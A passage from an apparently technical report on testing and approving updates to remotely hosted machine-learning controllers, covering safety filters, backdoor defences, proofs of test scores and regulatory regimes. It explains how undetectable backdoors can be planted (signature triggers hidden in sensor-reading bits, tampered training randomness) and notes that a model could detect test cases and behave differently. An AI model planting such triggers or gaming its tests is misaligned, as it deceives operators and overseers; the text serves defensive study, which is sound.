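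False measurements defeat the filter. Suppose the room is 9 degrees too warm but a faulty sensor reads 5 degrees low, so the filter receives x = 4. It accepts full heating, and the true deviation rises to 13.8. At the next step it receives 8.8 and allows −0.56, which leaves the room 16 degrees too warm, beyond the point where full cooling can bring it back. The plant could have detected an error, because the predicted reading was 7.8 and disturbances could explain only half a degree of the difference. But to find the true temperature, it would need a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults.

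A bad model can also waste energy indefinitely without triggering the filter. In the earlier calculation, which put no limit on heating or cooling, the unstable version with k = 2.3 drove the room more than ten degrees off target. With |u| ≤ 3, the swings stop growing at about 1.4 degrees. The room stays well inside its limits, so the filter never intervenes, but the equipment alternates between almost full heating and almost full cooling at every step. A check that the agreed model computed the command would detect a swap to this version.

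The filter also does not protect the plant's data. It checks incoming commands but has no control over what the provider does with the readings it receives. A substituted model could send perfect commands while its host sold records of when the building was empty.

No comparable filter exists for open-ended advice, such as a proposed treatment or a maintenance plan. Engineers can bound a cooling command because they have an equation for its effect on the room, but they have no such equation for how a reader will act on advice. If the advice leads to a command for a machine, the plant can check that command. For other advice, the operator still has to know which model wrote it and how well that model performed in tests.

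## Testing and approving an update

A new version can give a plant worse commands than the old one even when the plant has confirmed that the release is signed, that the provider is running it and that every calculation is correct. Somebody therefore has to test how the new version behaves before the plant relies on it.

### Backdoors that tests can't find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a secret pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can add one to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient test of its answers will reveal the backdoor.

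The construction uses a digital signature. The developer keeps the private key and builds the public key into the model, next to the original network. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise, as with practically every ordinary input, the model gives the original network's answer.

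Suppose a model reads 50 temperatures, each sent as a 32-bit number, and decides whether a pump runs. Together, the last 11 bits of each reading can hold a 512-bit signature, and altering those bits changes a reading of 20 degrees by less than 0.004 degrees. An attacker who can alter the readings can stop the pump by signing the remaining bits and hiding the signature in the last 11 bits of each reading. To find such an input by testing, the operator would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse), an assumption most modern cryptography also needs.

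An auditor who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it. The paper's second construction withstands such an audit, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The developer trains the network correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, even an auditor with the weights and the training data can't tell these numbers from genuine ones. A proof that the developer followed the agreed training procedure would therefore also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

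Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged. However, a model that never changes in training would look suspicious. The results prove that undetectable backdoors are possible but are not evidence that any provider has planted one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

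The 2022 paper also examines a defence called smoothing, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, it destroys the secret pattern. But a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a pattern that survives it, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different defence, which it compares to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The user asks the model about random inputs and combines the answers, instead of asking about the suspicious input or its neighbours.

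The room's model illustrates this because its commands are proportional to its readings. Suppose k should be 0.7, and the operator fears a backdoor at x = 2. The plant picks a random number, say −1.3, and requests commands for −1.3 and 3.3, which add up to 2. The model returns 0.91 and −2.31, which add up to −1.4, the correct command for 2. The model never receives the reading that would trigger the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 15% of ordinary readings, both answers in a pair are still right at least 70% of the time, so the plant can repeat the process and take the median result.

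This method works without access to the weights, so it suits a hosted model. It makes an assumption about the task rather than the model, namely that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as a shallow decision tree. An operator who knows that the right controller is linear could often fit one without the provider's help. The method is therefore useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't yet extend to language models.

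Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu treat defence against backdoors as a game. The attacker chooses the task and the backdoored model, but the input the defender has to judge is chosen at random. Defence is possible in some versions of this game and impossible in others. When an operator distrusts the provider of a large model, the safety filter at the plant remains the more dependable protection, because it limits a command whatever triggered it.

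### From the test set to full use

Most bad updates are honest mistakes, and ordinary testing finds many of them. A sensible process begins with a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases from the plant that the operator uses to compare each new version with the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines test data for medical devices in a way that also suits plants. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), developers never show the model test data during training, and test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.

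Testing an update is harder with a hosted model because the provider has already received every reading the plant sent it. If the provider retrains on that history, as Luo and colleagues did each day, a test set drawn from the same history partly measures memorization. The operator needs test readings that never left the site, for example from weeks when the fallback controller was running. Once the operator sends these readings to the provider for a test, it can't reuse them in later tests unless an attested session kept them secret.

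The operator also has to test the whole loop, for example in a simulated room, because a list of separate readings might not reveal that k = 2.3 is unstable.

Next, the operator can run the new version in shadow mode, recording its commands without carrying them out, as Simplex does with upgrades. This reveals slow answers, wrong formats and large disagreements with the old version at no risk to the equipment. But the old version still controls the room, so the new one is tested only under the conditions that the old one allows. With k = 1.0 and disturbances of up to 0.5 degrees per step, the deviation settles within 0.625 degrees. A new version that heated the room whenever it was more than two degrees too warm could therefore run in shadow mode for a year without the fault being noticed. The operator has to test conditions outside that range with simulations and recordings of unusual days.

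After that, the provider switches a few plants entirely to the updated model. If a fault affects one plant in 100, a trial at ten randomly chosen plants has about a 10% chance of including an affected one, and a trial at 100 plants has a 63% chance. Choosing plants that differ in climate, equipment and use makes a small trial more informative. The time of year also matters, because a two-week trial in May gives little evidence of how a heating controller will perform in January.

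### Conditions for going back

The operator and the provider should agree before the trial on what will end it. For the room, they might return to the old version if the deviation exceeds two degrees for three steps in a row, if the safety filter intervenes more than five times in a day, or if a week's energy use is 5% above the forecast for that weather. They should first check the old version's records to see how often it would have broken these limits. If it would have broken one on 1% of ordinary days, a harmless update has a 26% chance of failing a 30-day trial. The old version also has to remain approved and loaded, or the plant will only be able to return to its fallback.

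Written conditions matter most when the evidence is mixed, as it was before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good. After its own faults in 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Operators have often been more cautious than providers. For example, the line manager in Sha and colleagues' account refused an improvement.

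### Updates with a proven limit

Testing every version in full takes time, so some researchers want to prove in advance that a whole range of updates is acceptable. Suppose the operator requires the deviation in the room to at least halve at every step. Every k from 0.7 to 1.7 meets this requirement, so the provider can change k within that range without a new test. If training produces a k of 2.3, the provider uses the nearest permitted value, 1.7.

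*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) extends this to neural networks. The method gives each weight a permitted interval and calculates the worst result that any combination of permitted weights could produce on a set of test cases. It then widens the intervals as far as the required accuracy allows. Any later update that stays within the intervals is guaranteed to meet that accuracy on the test cases, whatever data or training method produced it. An auditor could check an update by comparing each weight with its interval.

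Giving each weight its own interval rules out many good updates. If the room's model used the sum of two weights as k, keeping each weight between 0.35 and 0.85 would guarantee an acceptable sum. But it would exclude the pair 0.1 and 1.0, whose sum of 1.1 is also acceptable.

The guarantee covers average accuracy on cases like those in the test set, and it needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 fresh cases and 95% confidence, the standard formula in the paper gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case score of 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

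The researchers tested small models or small parts of large ones:

| Starting model | What the updates could change | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Network with two convolutional layers | The whole network | Recognising handwritten digits, two new digits at a time |
| ResNet18, an image-recognition network | The final part only | Recognising objects, two new kinds at a time |
| Text models from several companies | One added layer | Detecting hate speech in new datasets, or judging sentiment in new languages |

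Training the digit network on two successive tasks took 43 seconds with the guarantee and 16 without it. The loss of flexibility was a bigger drawback than the extra time. In the hardest version of the digit test, a network confined to the basic intervals reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Average accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free. A provider that knows roughly what its next update is for can therefore get much better results from the method.

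The calculated bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give no results for updating a whole language model. A guarantee about an average also allows all the new errors to fall at one plant, and it doesn't rule out a backdoor that ordinary cases never trigger. For a small controller, an operator could demand a better guarantee about the behaviour of the loop itself, such as the range of k above.

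### Proving a test score

An operator who can't test a model may have to rely on the provider's test results. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that audits depend on documents the developer selects, and that independent retesting may be impractical when the model is secret.

South and colleagues describe a way to prove a model's test score without revealing its weights. The provider runs the committed model on every test case and produces a proof of inference for each. It then publishes all the proofs, or combines them into one that reveals only the final score. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights. Later, a customer can demand a proof for an ordinary answer and check that its hash matches the one in the test results. This prevents a provider from testing one model and then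 serving a cheaper one.

The costs in the paper, which dates from 2024, rise steeply with the size of the model. The last column multiplies its proving times by 1,000:

| Model | Weights | Time for one proof | Time for 1,000 proofs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | Under 2 minutes |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 5 minutes |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 52 minutes |
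| LSTM, a network for sequences | 29,000 | 35 s | 10 hours |
| nanoGPT, a very small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 32 days |

For the two sequence models, each proof covers only one step, such as one token. Newer systems are far faster. At the speed and price Solberg gives for Sable, a test of 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to a model with 32 billion weights would take about 26 hours and cost $64. But Sable's proofs gradually leak a closed model's weights, so the model's provider could safely run fewer than 20 such tests.

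A test score can mislead even when the proof of it is correct. South and colleagues warn that a provider could train a model specifically to do well on the test and then serve that same model, which would pass every check. Even with its weights unchanged, the model could detect test cases and behave differently on them, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests.

A provider can inflate its test score without training on the test. Suppose it makes 20 versions that are each right 90% of the time, tries them all on the same 1,000 cases and submits the best. If their errors are independent, the submitted version will score about 91.8% on average by luck alone, and the proof won't show that the other 19 were tried.

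The operator or an independent tester can prevent this by revealing the test cases only after the provider has published a commitment to one version. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a test set off the internet and publish only its hash, which would let outsiders confirm that the tester hadn't changed it. Once the provider has seen the cases, the tester needs new ones for the next update. An operator with its own secret cases can send them to the committed model and ask for a proof of each answer. The provider's published score is more useful to regulators, or to operators too small to build a test set.

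Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) present such proofs in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* as evidence for an auditor to weigh, not as a finding that a system complies with the law. They think full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to occasional audits on demand. The earlier survey found that most research covers proofs of inference, and much less covers training and data preparation, where many backdoors would enter.

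### Which changes need new approval

Laws and standards differ in how much a company may change before it needs a new approval. Four sets of rules illustrate the range:

| Rules | Changes that need no new approval | Does a change made only at the provider count? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for medical devices | Changes in an authorised plan, and changes too small to affect safety or effectiveness significantly | Yes, if it changes how the device's software works | The device manufacturer |
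| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Changes planned in the original assessment, and changes that affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose | Yes | The company that supplies the system under its own name |
| UN Regulation 156, for vehicle software | Updates that don't affect the approved features of the vehicle type | Unclear, if nothing changes on the vehicle | The vehicle manufacturer |
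| IEC 61511, for safety systems in the process industries | Like-for-like replacements | Only if it affects the safety system or the assumptions behind its design | The plant's operator |

The FDA's approach comes closest to what a remotely updated controller needs. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, those changes need no new application, even if software makes them automatically. The current edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this three-part plan and describes it as a way to improve devices repeatedly while keeping them safe.

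Manufacturers record minor changes in their own files and, for devices that went through the strictest approval process, also report them to the FDA periodically. When a company seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an older one, it must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan, which limits gradual drift.

The FDA defines device software by its function, so new weights on a distant server should count the same as new weights on a bedside monitor. If a manufacturer rents a general language model and requests it by an alias, the provider could change the device without the manufacturer's knowledge, and no plan would cover the change. The manufacturer needs a fixed version, or a contract that requires the provider to give notice and time for testing.

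### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the supplier set out in advance and documented don't count as substantial. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but an ordinary office's temperature control would rarely qualify.

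The Act covers companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so hosting the model abroad doesn't avoid it. The Act's "provider" is the company that supplies the complete system under its own name, which may not be the company that hosts the model. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the supplier's duties.

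For most infrastructure systems, the supplier carries out the assessment without an outside body. An operator that wants an independent check of each update has to ask for one in its contract.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

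The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where sector law mainly applies, because applying both sets of rules could create overlaps, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. An operator of an AI-controlled industrial machine will therefore mainly have to follow the machinery regulation.

Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A remote update in 2028 could therefore bring a plant from 2026 under the Act, even if nobody touches the equipment on site.

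### Vehicles and process plants

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to run an approved system for managing software updates. They must assess and record whether each update affects any feature the authorities approved for that type of vehicle. If it does, they must seek an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number links the relevant software to the approval.

The regulation describes an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, which fits a file sent to a car much better than a new model on a server that the car consults. A manufacturer could argue that changing the model on the server falls outside the regulation, but the vehicle's behaviour might no longer match what the authority approved. Asking the authority before relying on a remote model would be safer than depending on that argument.

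IEC 61511 is an international standard for the systems that shut down a chemical plant or refinery in an emergency. It requires the operator to analyse the effect on safety, authorise the change, and repeat the affected parts of the design and testing before changing such a system. These duties are internal, and national law determines what the operator must report to a regulator.

A remote model would normally belong to the ordinary control system, which the standard treats separately from the safety system, but it can still undermine the safety system's design. Suppose the designers expected one emergency shutdown every ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If an updated model controls the plant so roughly that the plant needs an emergency shutdown every year, an accident would happen about once in 100 years, even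 though the safety system hasn't changed. The standard requires operators to compare the actual number of demands on the safety system with the number its designers assumed. A rise in demands after a remote update is a reason to return to the old version and reopen the safety assessment.
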